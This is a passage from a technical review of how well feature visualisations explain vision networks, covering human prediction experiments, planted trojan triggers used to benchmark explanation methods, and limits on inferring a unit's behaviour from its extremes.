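| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72 | 91 |
| Online repeat, nine strong and nine weak | 65 | 84 |
| Second experiment, one strong | 65 | 73 |

The 82 per cent figure is the highest of three estimates for the same kind of references. The second experiment included laypeople and left out hand-picked channels, but neither change seems large enough to explain the fall to 72 per cent. The online repeat covered only channels with 3 by 3 filters, and its participants had much less practice.

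Natural references may have an unfair advantage, because participants choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to tell us how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if we want to know what a channel responds to in ordinary images, but less so if we want to know what excites it most, since the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski's team also tried stopping the optimisation once a synthetic image matched the activation of a photograph. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable content, so matching the activations would not have made the synthetic references more useful.

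The results also varied widely between channels. For channel 451 in layer mixed4d, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. For channel 844 in mixed5b, it was the other way round. Ten answers are too few to be sure about any single channel, but natural references are not always more helpful.

### Easy questions and hand-picked channels

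Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each channel. For each question, they took the right answer from the top 110 and the wrong one from the bottom 20. They chose these extremes to estimate the best performance that the references could support.

Participants can answer correctly on extreme cases with only a vague idea of what a channel detects. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 for dog fur, 6 for cat fur and −4 for a clear sky. A participant who thinks that the channel detects animals will always choose the dog over the sky. The same participant would have to guess between the dog and a cat, but the experiment included no such comparison. Borowski's team also measured activations before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so some of the differences that participants could learn from the weak references never reach the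 next layer.

The experiments also tested whether published examples are misleadingly clear. The first experiment included nine channels chosen for their interpretable images, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant for either synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59). With only ten participants, such a test can easily miss a moderate difference. When Borowski and colleagues analysed both kinds of reference together, the difference was significant (p = 0.035), though they describe it as small. Experts and laypeople did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with natural references.

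Participants can do well on random channels even if those channels have no clear meaning, because they can pick the right photograph from a colour or a texture without being able to say what the channel detects. When Borowski's team looked through the questions, they were often surprised that people had found the right answer. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Their average rating was close to zero on a scale from −100 to 100, even though all three channels they rated came from the hand-picked set.

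### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation isolates the causes of a unit's response. If so, synthetic images should especially help people predict how that response changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdsourced participants and more than 12,000 trials.

The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. The square's sides were 40 per cent as long as the image's, so it hid 16 per cent of the picture. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

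The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet and had five conditions, with 50 participants in each after exclusions. One group saw no reference images. The other groups saw nine images that activated the channel strongly, which were either synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The table also includes two simple rules that don't require reference images.

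| Basis for the choice | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No references | 60 |
| Synthetic images | 67 |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred references | 66 to 67 in each condition |
| Leave the main object uncovered | 63 |
| Cover the patch with less contrast | 63 |

Participants did better with any of the four kinds of reference than with none, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others, even when combined with photographs. The small gains do not seem to come from careless participants. The two lead researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdsourced participants.

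Part of the reason may be that the square was too coarse. Suppose a synthetic image correctly shows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes and not to the rest of its head. A large square that covers the eyes also covers much of the head, so someone who believes the channel detects whole heads will usually give the same answer as someone who knows it detects eyes. The test could therefore miss the precision that synthetic images supposedly offer. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limited how exactly they could cover the important part of the image.

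Accuracy depended more on the channel than on the kind of reference. Participants did worse than chance for one channel in layer mixed3b and very well for one in mixed5a. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Their choices agreed most closely with those of a program that predicts which parts of a picture attract attention. This suggests that many participants relied partly on what stood out in the photograph, whatever references they had.

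The results are evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, but they don't refute it for smaller or more precise changes.

### Testing MACO with class units

The synthetic images in these experiments came from the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues used a similar task with covered photographs to test MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its average across real photographs. They recruited 191 people and analysed answers from 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance.

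One group of participants saw images from the 2017 method, a second saw MACO images, a third saw MACO images with the less important areas made transparent, and a fourth saw no images. Each participant answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT). All the units were class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot".

In a pilot with 42 people, Fel's team placed one of the squares where it left the activation highest, as Zimmermann's team had done. The square often landed on the background, and people who saw no visualisations were still right 83 per cent of the time. In the main study, the team therefore placed it over another object or another part of the same object.

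Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group without images and the group with images from the 2017 method, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Fel and colleagues report the differences as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Compared with no images, the gain was 0.92 for plain MACO images and 0.69 for those with transparent areas. If the group without images had scored 60 per cent, the MACO groups would have scored about 79 and 75 per cent.

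Fel's team conclude that the 2017 method does not help people understand these networks. But their figures imply that it raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.26, which would raise accuracy from 60 per cent to about 66. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar gain, from 60 to 67 per cent, to be significant. The 2017 images may therefore have helped a little in both studies.

It is also unclear whether MACO is more useful for some networks than for others. Participants found ViT harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, but this comparison includes the people who saw no images, so the difficulty could lie in the covered photographs rather than the visualisations. A statistical model that let the benefit of each method vary between networks fitted the data almost exactly as well as one that did not.

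Predicting the activation of a class unit differs from predicting that of a channel in the middle of a network because class units have names. A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can reasonably choose the photograph that shows more of the broccoli. An ordinary photograph of broccoli, or even the word "broccoli", might have worked as well, but the study had no group that saw natural examples or class names. We therefore cannot tell how much the MACO images helped beyond identifying the class.

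The same example shows how usefulness differs from faithfulness. A stock photograph could raise a participant's score even though nobody used the network to make it. Unconstrained activation maximisation produces noise that does excite the unit, but this noise would help hardly anyone choose between two photographs. Prediction experiments can show that a picture is useful to a person for a certain task, but showing that it is faithful to the network's computation requires measurements inside the network or a network with a planted trigger that the researchers already know.

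### Comparing networks and the problem of elimination

Some studies compare how well people can predict the units of different networks, as a measure of how interpretable each network is. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) made such comparisons. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports using the choice between two photographs to test 720 units, 80 from each of nine networks. It concludes that more capable networks are not necessarily more interpretable. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

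However, a participant can answer correctly by working out what a unit does not detect. Suppose the weakly activating references all show corn, while the strongly activating ones have no obvious common feature. If one of the two photographs shows corn, the participant can choose the other. Some participants had already described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in interviews.

Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination could help. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, about 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal little or nothing about what excites the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people), both significantly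 above chance.

A score of 80 per cent can therefore mean different things for different networks. Colin's team subtracted these baselines from the original scores, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, reversing their original ranking.

However, the reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. A network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement, so each further point may be harder to gain. Suppose the strong references let a participant answer a share $u$ of the questions, and elimination independently allows a share $e$. The participant guesses the rest and gets half of them right. Accuracy is then

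$$a = 1 - \frac{(1-u)(1-e)}{2}$$

In the control experiment, $u$ is zero. If $a_0$ is the accuracy there, one can solve for $u$:

$$u = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For ResNet-50, this gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40, or about 0.58. For ViT-B/32, it gives (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464, or about 0.57. With this correction, the two networks score almost the same. The control is good evidence that the raw scores are not comparable, but it is not good evidence that people understand ViT-B/32 better.

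Elimination is less of a problem for comparing synthetic and natural references. In Borowski's second experiment, two of the four versions had no weakly activating references, and participants still did better with natural images in both. But elimination may have increased the advantage of natural images in the main version, because a natural reference for weak activation resembles the wrong photograph more than a synthetic one does.

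### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In the first, participants click where they think a feature occurs in a new photograph. In the second, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

They applied both tasks to six vision transformers. Two, a small and a larger ViT, learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which researchers train on large collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. All but the small ViT were similar in size.

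Colin's team used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as the targets instead of single units, because single units are often polysemantic. They trained an SAE on the last layer of each network, which gave 3,840 features for the small ViT and 7,680 for each of the others. They also trained a linear classifier on top of each network. For each of 559 photographs of different kinds of things, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, excluding features active on more than 10 per cent of image patches. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. Most earlier experiments had sampled units without considering how much they mattered to a prediction.

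For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and nine heatmaps showing where it occurred in those photographs. About 440 people took part. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks for attention and understanding.

The score for a click depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with less heat than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with less heat than the average. The score is

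$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds only to a dog's nose, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 90 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.1/0.4 = 0.75, while one on a pixel hotter than 40 per cent scores 0.25.

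Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat, and random clicks do not always average 0.5. In the example, 80 per cent of random clicks would land in the cooler area and average 0.25, while the other 20 per cent would average 0.75, giving an overall average of 0.35. For a more diffuse feature, with half its pixels below the average heat, the overall average would be 0.5. Random clicks therefore score lower on features confined to a small area, so scores are not on exactly the same scale for every feature.

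Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and image crops around the points of highest activation in the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and crops have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

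The table gives the median scores, with clicks scored from 0 to 100. The second column gives the scores for the same clicks after Colin's team replaced the heatmaps with ones from a different method.

| Network | Clicks | Clicks, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger ViT | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
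| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The larger ViT did better than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. These measures use very different tasks and scoring methods, so the consistent result is stronger evidence than any single score. The size of the gap is less certain, because the larger ViT's lead over DINOv3 in clicks shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4 with the other heatmaps. The small ViT also falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP with those heatmaps.

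Participants' confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement. A researcher who judges features by how clear they seem could therefore prefer a network whose features people often misread.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but that people can't easily understand. Another possible explanation is that all the photographs came from ImageNet, which may not contain good examples of everything that a model trained on a broader collection has learned. The SAEs could also contribute, since the features depend on the SAE as well as the network. Colin's team trained a second SAE for each network, which reproduced between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features. Counting only these features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, so unstable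 features do not explain the main result.

The study also looked for properties of a network that correlate with interpretable features. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was in a small part of the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The first two correlations are partly an artefact of the method, because the measure of concentration, the click scores and the crops for plausibility all used the same heatmap method. Participants also saw heatmaps as part of the explanation, and a small bright spot is easier to interpret than a diffuse glow. Concentrated features may therefore be easier to explain with heatmaps, but not necessarily with other methods.

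With only six networks, the other correlations would have to reach about ±0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a real relationship. Colin's team conclude that interpretability is largely independent of how well a network performs. But for classifying images and for marking objects in them, all the correlations between performance and interpretability were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These results would also fit a trade-off in which more capable networks have less interpretable features.

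Every participant saw the MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the results do not show what effect the MACO image had on its own. The photographs and heatmaps might have been enough without it, and it could have helped with some features and misled people about others. Testing this would require removing the MACO image for a random half of the participants and comparing their clicks and descriptions with the other half's.

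## Tests with planted faults

In a prediction experiment, researchers know how strongly a photograph activates a unit, but not why. If they plant a fault in the network, they know the reason too. For example, they might train a classifier to output "cicada" whenever a picture contains a fork. A correct explanation of the "cicada" output should then reveal the fork, so researchers can mark each explanation right or wrong. Security researchers call such a fault a trojan and the feature that activates it the trigger.

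### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used planted faults to compare explanation methods. They relabelled a small share of training images that contained a trigger and continued training a ResNet50 on them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked (per cent) |
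|---|---|---|
| Patch, a small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92 to 98 |
| Style, a texture imposed on the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82 to 100 |
| Natural feature, an object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31 to 43 |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one class. The green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans.

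For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and Casper's team kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, who looked at these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Four versions of feature visualisation

Four of the seven existing methods were versions of activation maximisation, one for each combination of two kinds of target and two ways of describing the image. One target was the score of the class that the trigger produced, such as "cicada". The other was a set of ten units in the layer before the class scores. Casper's team chose these units by doubling each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and keeping the ten that raised the class score most.

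They represented the image with either the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 method or a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the search changes the network's weights instead of the pixels.

The other existing methods came from research on attacks and their detection. TABOR searches for a trigger while penalising large ones. An adversarial patch is a small image optimised to change the classifier's output when pasted into many different photographs. A third method uses an image generator to search for such patches. Casper's team added two variants of this third method. One retrains the generator, and the other, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that activate the network much as the generated patches do.

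The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
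| Patch from a generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With the 2017 coordinates, people did no better than guessing. With a CPPN and the same target (the class score), they were right three times as often. For the smiley emoji, accuracy rose from 12 to 97 per cent. The network and its fault were the same in both cases, so activation maximisation may reveal a fault with one image prior that it misses with another.

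Visualising inner units was less successful than visualising the class score, at least with a CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that many of the chosen units had little to do with the trigger. The way they chose the units may also have contributed. A unit that responds only to smiley emojis has an activation of zero on photographs without one, so doubling its activation would have no effect and the procedure would overlook it.

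The generator's patches, the best single method, score 10 points higher than the CPPN images of class scores, but the whole lead comes from two triggers, the sandwich and the donut. On the other ten triggers, the CPPN images score 42 per cent and the patches 41. A ranking based on 12 triggers could easily change with a different set.

Some scores are far below chance, which means the images resembled one of the wrong options. Only 1 per cent of people recognised the fork from the retrained generator's images. Casper told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, that participants had answered "bowl". The images had something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle, with stripes like fork tines behind it. He thought he would have answered "fork" because he knew that stripes often excite units strongly. The participants had no such training, so the scores may understate what an expert could learn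 from the images.

Casper's team also gave the questions to CLIP, which did worse than people overall. For the sandwich, however, CLIP gave the right option an average confidence of 77 per cent when shown the Fourier images of the class score, while only 11 per cent of people chose it. The images might contain traces of a sandwich that people can't see. But CLIP also gave the sandwich high confidence with TABOR's images, so it may tend to choose "sandwich" when an image is unclear.

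### What synthesis can find that a dataset cannot

Casper's team gave 16 attribution methods the easier task of marking a patch trigger in images that already contained one. The score was the correlation between the attribution map and the area the patch covered. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image as Zeiler and Fergus did, beat it consistently.

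This measure may score some correct maps too low. If the network recognises the smiley emoji by its eyes and mouth, a map that marks only those is correct but correlates weakly with the whole patch. The scores are also on a different scale from the percentages of right answers, so they can't be used to measure how much better the synthesis methods are.

The main argument for synthesis, which does not depend on these scores, is that activation maximisation needs only the network. Attribution needs a picture that contains the trigger, and someone who has several such pictures could often find the fault by looking for what they have in common. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in the prediction experiments, but they came from a collection that contained good examples of what the channels detect. Ranking photographs by their activations can't reveal a green star if none of them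 contains one.

However, the training dataset did contain the planted triggers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a prediction to particular regions of particular training images, and reports that this exposes patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution misses. Synthesis is therefore most useful to people who have the network but not its training data, or who have too much data to search.

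Strong priors also weaken the argument. Casper told AXRP that the better synthesis methods often rely on a generator trained on a dataset, and that this generator might not be much better than the dataset at revealing unusual triggers. SNAFUE has the same limit because it can only show images from its collection of about 265,000.

### Why the correct picture may not show the trigger

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a different objection. A network with a planted fault still recognises most cicadas in the ordinary way, so a picture made for "cicada" should show a cicada. Suppose that filling part of the image with cicadas adds 10 to the score and filling the same part with forks adds 4. The highest-scoring image then contains only cicadas, which correctly shows what activates the class unit most but doesn't reveal the fault.

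One remedy is to penalise any resemblance to the ordinary class. If the penalty lowers the cicadas' score by 8 and leaves the forks' score unchanged, the forks score higher, 4 to 2. But the search then looks for what else activates the unit instead of what activates it most, and a researcher who doesn't suspect a fault may not think to run it.

### The 2024 competition

Casper's team then invited others to improve on their best result, the 49 per cent that people achieved with images from all nine methods. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, two of which used the remedy above. Yun's team retrained an image generator to produce patches that change the network's answer but do not resemble the target class. Moore's team optimised a patch under a similar constraint, then used CLIP to describe it in words and a diffusion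 model to turn the patch and description into a clearer picture.

Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pixels directly under a weak prior. They found that maximising the class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class and hide subtle ones such as triggers, as Filan's objection predicts. They maximised a cosine similarity instead, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Nicolson's entry used concept vectors. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, make a CAV from a word, without any example pictures. CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so they train a linear map $h$ from that space to the activations of the network under study. For a concept $c$ and a class $k$, the vector and the sensitivity are

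$$v_c = h(\Psi(c)), \qquad S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot v_c$$

where $\Psi(c)$ is CLIP's representation of the word and $w_k$ contains the weights that produce the class score from the last layer before it. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, so the sensitivity is the same for every image, and a large step along the vector has a proportionally large effect. This avoids TCAV's problem with infinitesimal steps. It still doesn't guarantee that a real fork would move the activations along the vector for "fork".

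To find the triggers, Nicolson compared the faulty network's sensitivities with those of an ordinary network. For example, if the sensitivity of "cicada" to "insect" is 2 in both networks, while its sensitivity to "fork" is 0.9 in the faulty network and 0.1 in the ordinary one, then "fork" has the larger difference (0.8 against 0), even though "insect" has the higher sensitivity. The method can only find triggers on its list of words.

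According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, Yun's team set a new record for helping people recognise the 12 triggers. Moore's team came second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. None of the teams' methods solved the problem of style triggers.

The network also contained four secret triggers, all natural features. Entrants could use any method to find them and had one guess for each. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE.

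| Entry | Spoon ("lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

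These results are stronger evidence than the multiple-choice scores, because the entrants had no list of options. But they knew that the network had a fault, which classes it affected, and that each trigger was an everyday object. Nguyen's guess of boxing gloves shows how easily people can mistake an ordinary association with the class for the trigger.

More recent work has also tested whether a program can tell faulty networks from clean ones. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model guided by the classifier, and reports up to 7.1 per cent higher accuracy than other methods on a standard benchmark. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a detector that compares a network with an earlier, clean version of itself. The detector was more accurate than all the other methods in 24 of 32 combinations of attack and dataset, and equalled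 the best in seven. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023 and 2024, because a program can correctly flag a network without helping anyone understand what triggers the fault.

### Hidden patterns in a recognisable picture

Casper and colleagues warn that an image can affect a network through a hidden motif instead of the features that people recognise, so the network may not be responding to the fork in a synthetic image that clearly shows one. Choosing "fork" from eight options can't rule this out in general, but the problem matters less in the benchmark because the researchers already know that forks trigger the fault.

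Researchers can test an unplanted fault by replacing the synthetic image with a photograph of the same thing and checking whether the effect remains. SNAFUE automates this test. In a separate experiment on a ResNet-18, Casper's team tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the pictures, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. The features people could see in the synthetic patches may not have caused the mistakes, or the collection of natural patches may have lacked a close enough match.

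Natural patches worked more often between similar classes, and some revealed faults that nobody had planted. For example, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could change the network's label to "carton", and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could change it to "tricycle". Casper's team attribute both to biases in the training data.

### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

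Planting a fault tends to create a strong association, so Casper and colleagues caution that real faults may be much harder to find. But the strength of the association does not explain which triggers people recognised in the benchmark. Style triggers worked at least 82 per cent of the time and were rarely recognised, while natural features worked less than half the time and were often recognised. The image priors are a more likely explanation, since a generator trained on photographs can draw a sandwich more easily than a texture without an object. The answer options also differed, with words for natural features and pictures for the other triggers.

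The choice of triggers favours strong priors more generally. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised entrants to use highly constrained images because people can recognise all the triggers. A natural fault might depend on a faint texture that such images would leave out.

Natural-feature triggers are the most like real faults, because ordinary networks also learn to associate forks with food. But the benchmark paired triggers with classes at random, and a fork is obviously out of place in a picture of "cicada". A viewer could see an arm in a picture of "dumbbell" without suspecting a fault, because an arm doesn't look out of place there.

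Nicolson, Gal and Noble planted a more realistic fault in a network that reads chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, from the training data, so the network could use the device as a sign of the disease. Of the 50 sentences to which its "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive, 44 mentioned support devices and only two related to the disease.

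For a network trained on the full data, 13 of the 50 sentences still mentioned support devices. That network might also rely on these devices, since patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube, or the 13 sentences might be errors of the method. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which, because they had not planted this association and so did not know whether the network used it.

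## How far a maximum predicts the response to ordinary images

When researchers plant a fault in a network, they can check an explanation against a known answer. An ordinary network has no such answer, but they can still check whether a visualisation excites a unit in the same way photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made this check layer by layer in GoogLeNet. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from the inputs that give its highest and lowest activations.

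### Comparing activations layer by layer

Suppose a network's "cat" unit responds to photographs of cats because earlier channels have detected paws, ears and fur. A visualisation that explains this response should activate many of the same channels. If it excites the unit through other channels, it does not show how photographs of cats do so.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the units that give the class scores, because each one should respond to a known class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with Lucent, using the 2017 method but only 512 steps. They recorded the activations that these visualisations and ImageNet photographs produced in 138 layers and sub-layers, leaving out photographs the network had misclassified. They estimated that comparing the photographs of all 1,000 classes with each other would have taken about 1,800 years.

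For each layer, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of images. This ranks all of a layer's activations by size for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Pairs of photographs set the scale. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a photograph and a visualisation of its class. The similarity score is then

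$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose that in one layer, the activations for two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.5, those for a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and those for a photograph of a cat and the "cat" visualisation 0.32. The score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the visualisation resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble each other.

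The average score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of a different class were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

### Reasons for the low similarity

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar kind of image would get a low score, using NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that are not among ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network processed two photographs from the same NINCO class much more similarly than an ImageNet photograph and the visualisation of its class. An ordinary change of subject therefore doesn't explain the visualisations' low scores. Visualisations may be even further from the training data than NINCO is, which could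 explain the scores, but the network would still be processing them differently from photographs.

The measure also depends on where patterns lie in the image, because the correlation compares activations position by position. Suppose an "ear" channel has the activations 0, 5, 0 and 0 at four positions for a photograph and 0, 0, 0 and 5 for a visualisation. The channel responds equally strongly to both, but the correlation is −0.33. Photographs of a class often show the object near the centre, whereas visualisations tend to repeat it across the picture, so layout may account for part of the gap. It may also contribute to the rise in the last third, where the grids are coarser. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images would show how much layout matters.

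Similarity was likely to rise somewhat towards the output anyway, because the search maximises the class score and the last layers feed directly into it. Geirhos and colleagues caution that high similarity in these layers does not prove that the same earlier channels produced the activations.

The paper concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. Its measurement supports a narrower claim, because it covers only the class units of one network and pictures made with one method. Many published visualisations show channels in the middle of a network, where fewer layers lie between the pixels and the target. The similarity could be higher or lower for these channels.

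Related evidence for class units comes from other networks. When Görgün and colleagues applied the 2017 method to five networks, the networks assigned only 16 to 60 per cent of the pictures to the intended class, although the search had maximised that class's score. They also mapped the activations just before ResNet50's class scores in two dimensions. Photographs of five dog breeds formed five separate clusters, while the visualisations of all five breeds clustered together, away from the photographs. Such maps can distort distances, but this one suggests that in some networks the mismatch between visualisations and photographs lasts almost to the output.

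### Pictures that pass the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the same kind of check to pictures that start from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. The method maximises

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \|$$

where $a$ is the target activation, $\tau$ a random transformation and $f_\ell$ the activations of a chosen layer, usually an early one. The second term penalises the picture if the network's response to it in that layer moves away from its response to the photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

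Conventional visualisations again had a low correlation with photographs of their class. The new pictures had a higher average correlation with these photographs than the photographs had with each other. This can happen when the photographs have different backgrounds. For example, two photographs of cats might have the activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first channel responds to cats and the other two respond to different backgrounds. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. A picture with the activations (1, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, because it has no background.

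A good score is weak evidence for this method, however, because the penalty already favours pictures whose activations resemble those of a photograph. The original photograph, unaltered, would also pass. VITAL would presumably do well for the same reason.

A natural-looking picture can still mislead. One example in *Feature Accentuation* started from a photograph of an iguana and targeted "school bus", one of the classes whose scores the iguana lowered most. The search changed the picture substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph.

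Geirhos and colleagues regard their check as necessary but not sufficient. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network so that its visualisations changed completely but its accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. This raises the question of how much we can learn about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its maximum, even if the search finds that maximum exactly.

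Their theory treats a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations. Each colour value in an image lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation. An ideal visualisation gives four pieces of information:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min}, \, x_{\max}, \, f_{\min}, \, f_{\max})$$

A decoder, $D$, is any rule that takes an image with a unit's lowest activation, an image with its highest, and the two activations, and predicts the unit's activation for every possible image. Someone who looks at the two pictures and guesses how the unit will respond to new photographs is acting as a decoder. The proofs apply to any decoder, however clever.

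One decoder requires no insight at all. It predicts the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, so its error never exceeds half the range:

$$\| f - D(\Phi(f)) \|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The symbol $\| \cdot \|_\infty$ denotes the largest error over all possible images.

According to the first theorem, no decoder can guarantee a better result, even if the user knows that the function belongs to a certain class, such as the functions that neural networks can compute. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in the class, there is a function $f'$ in the same class with the same extremes, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

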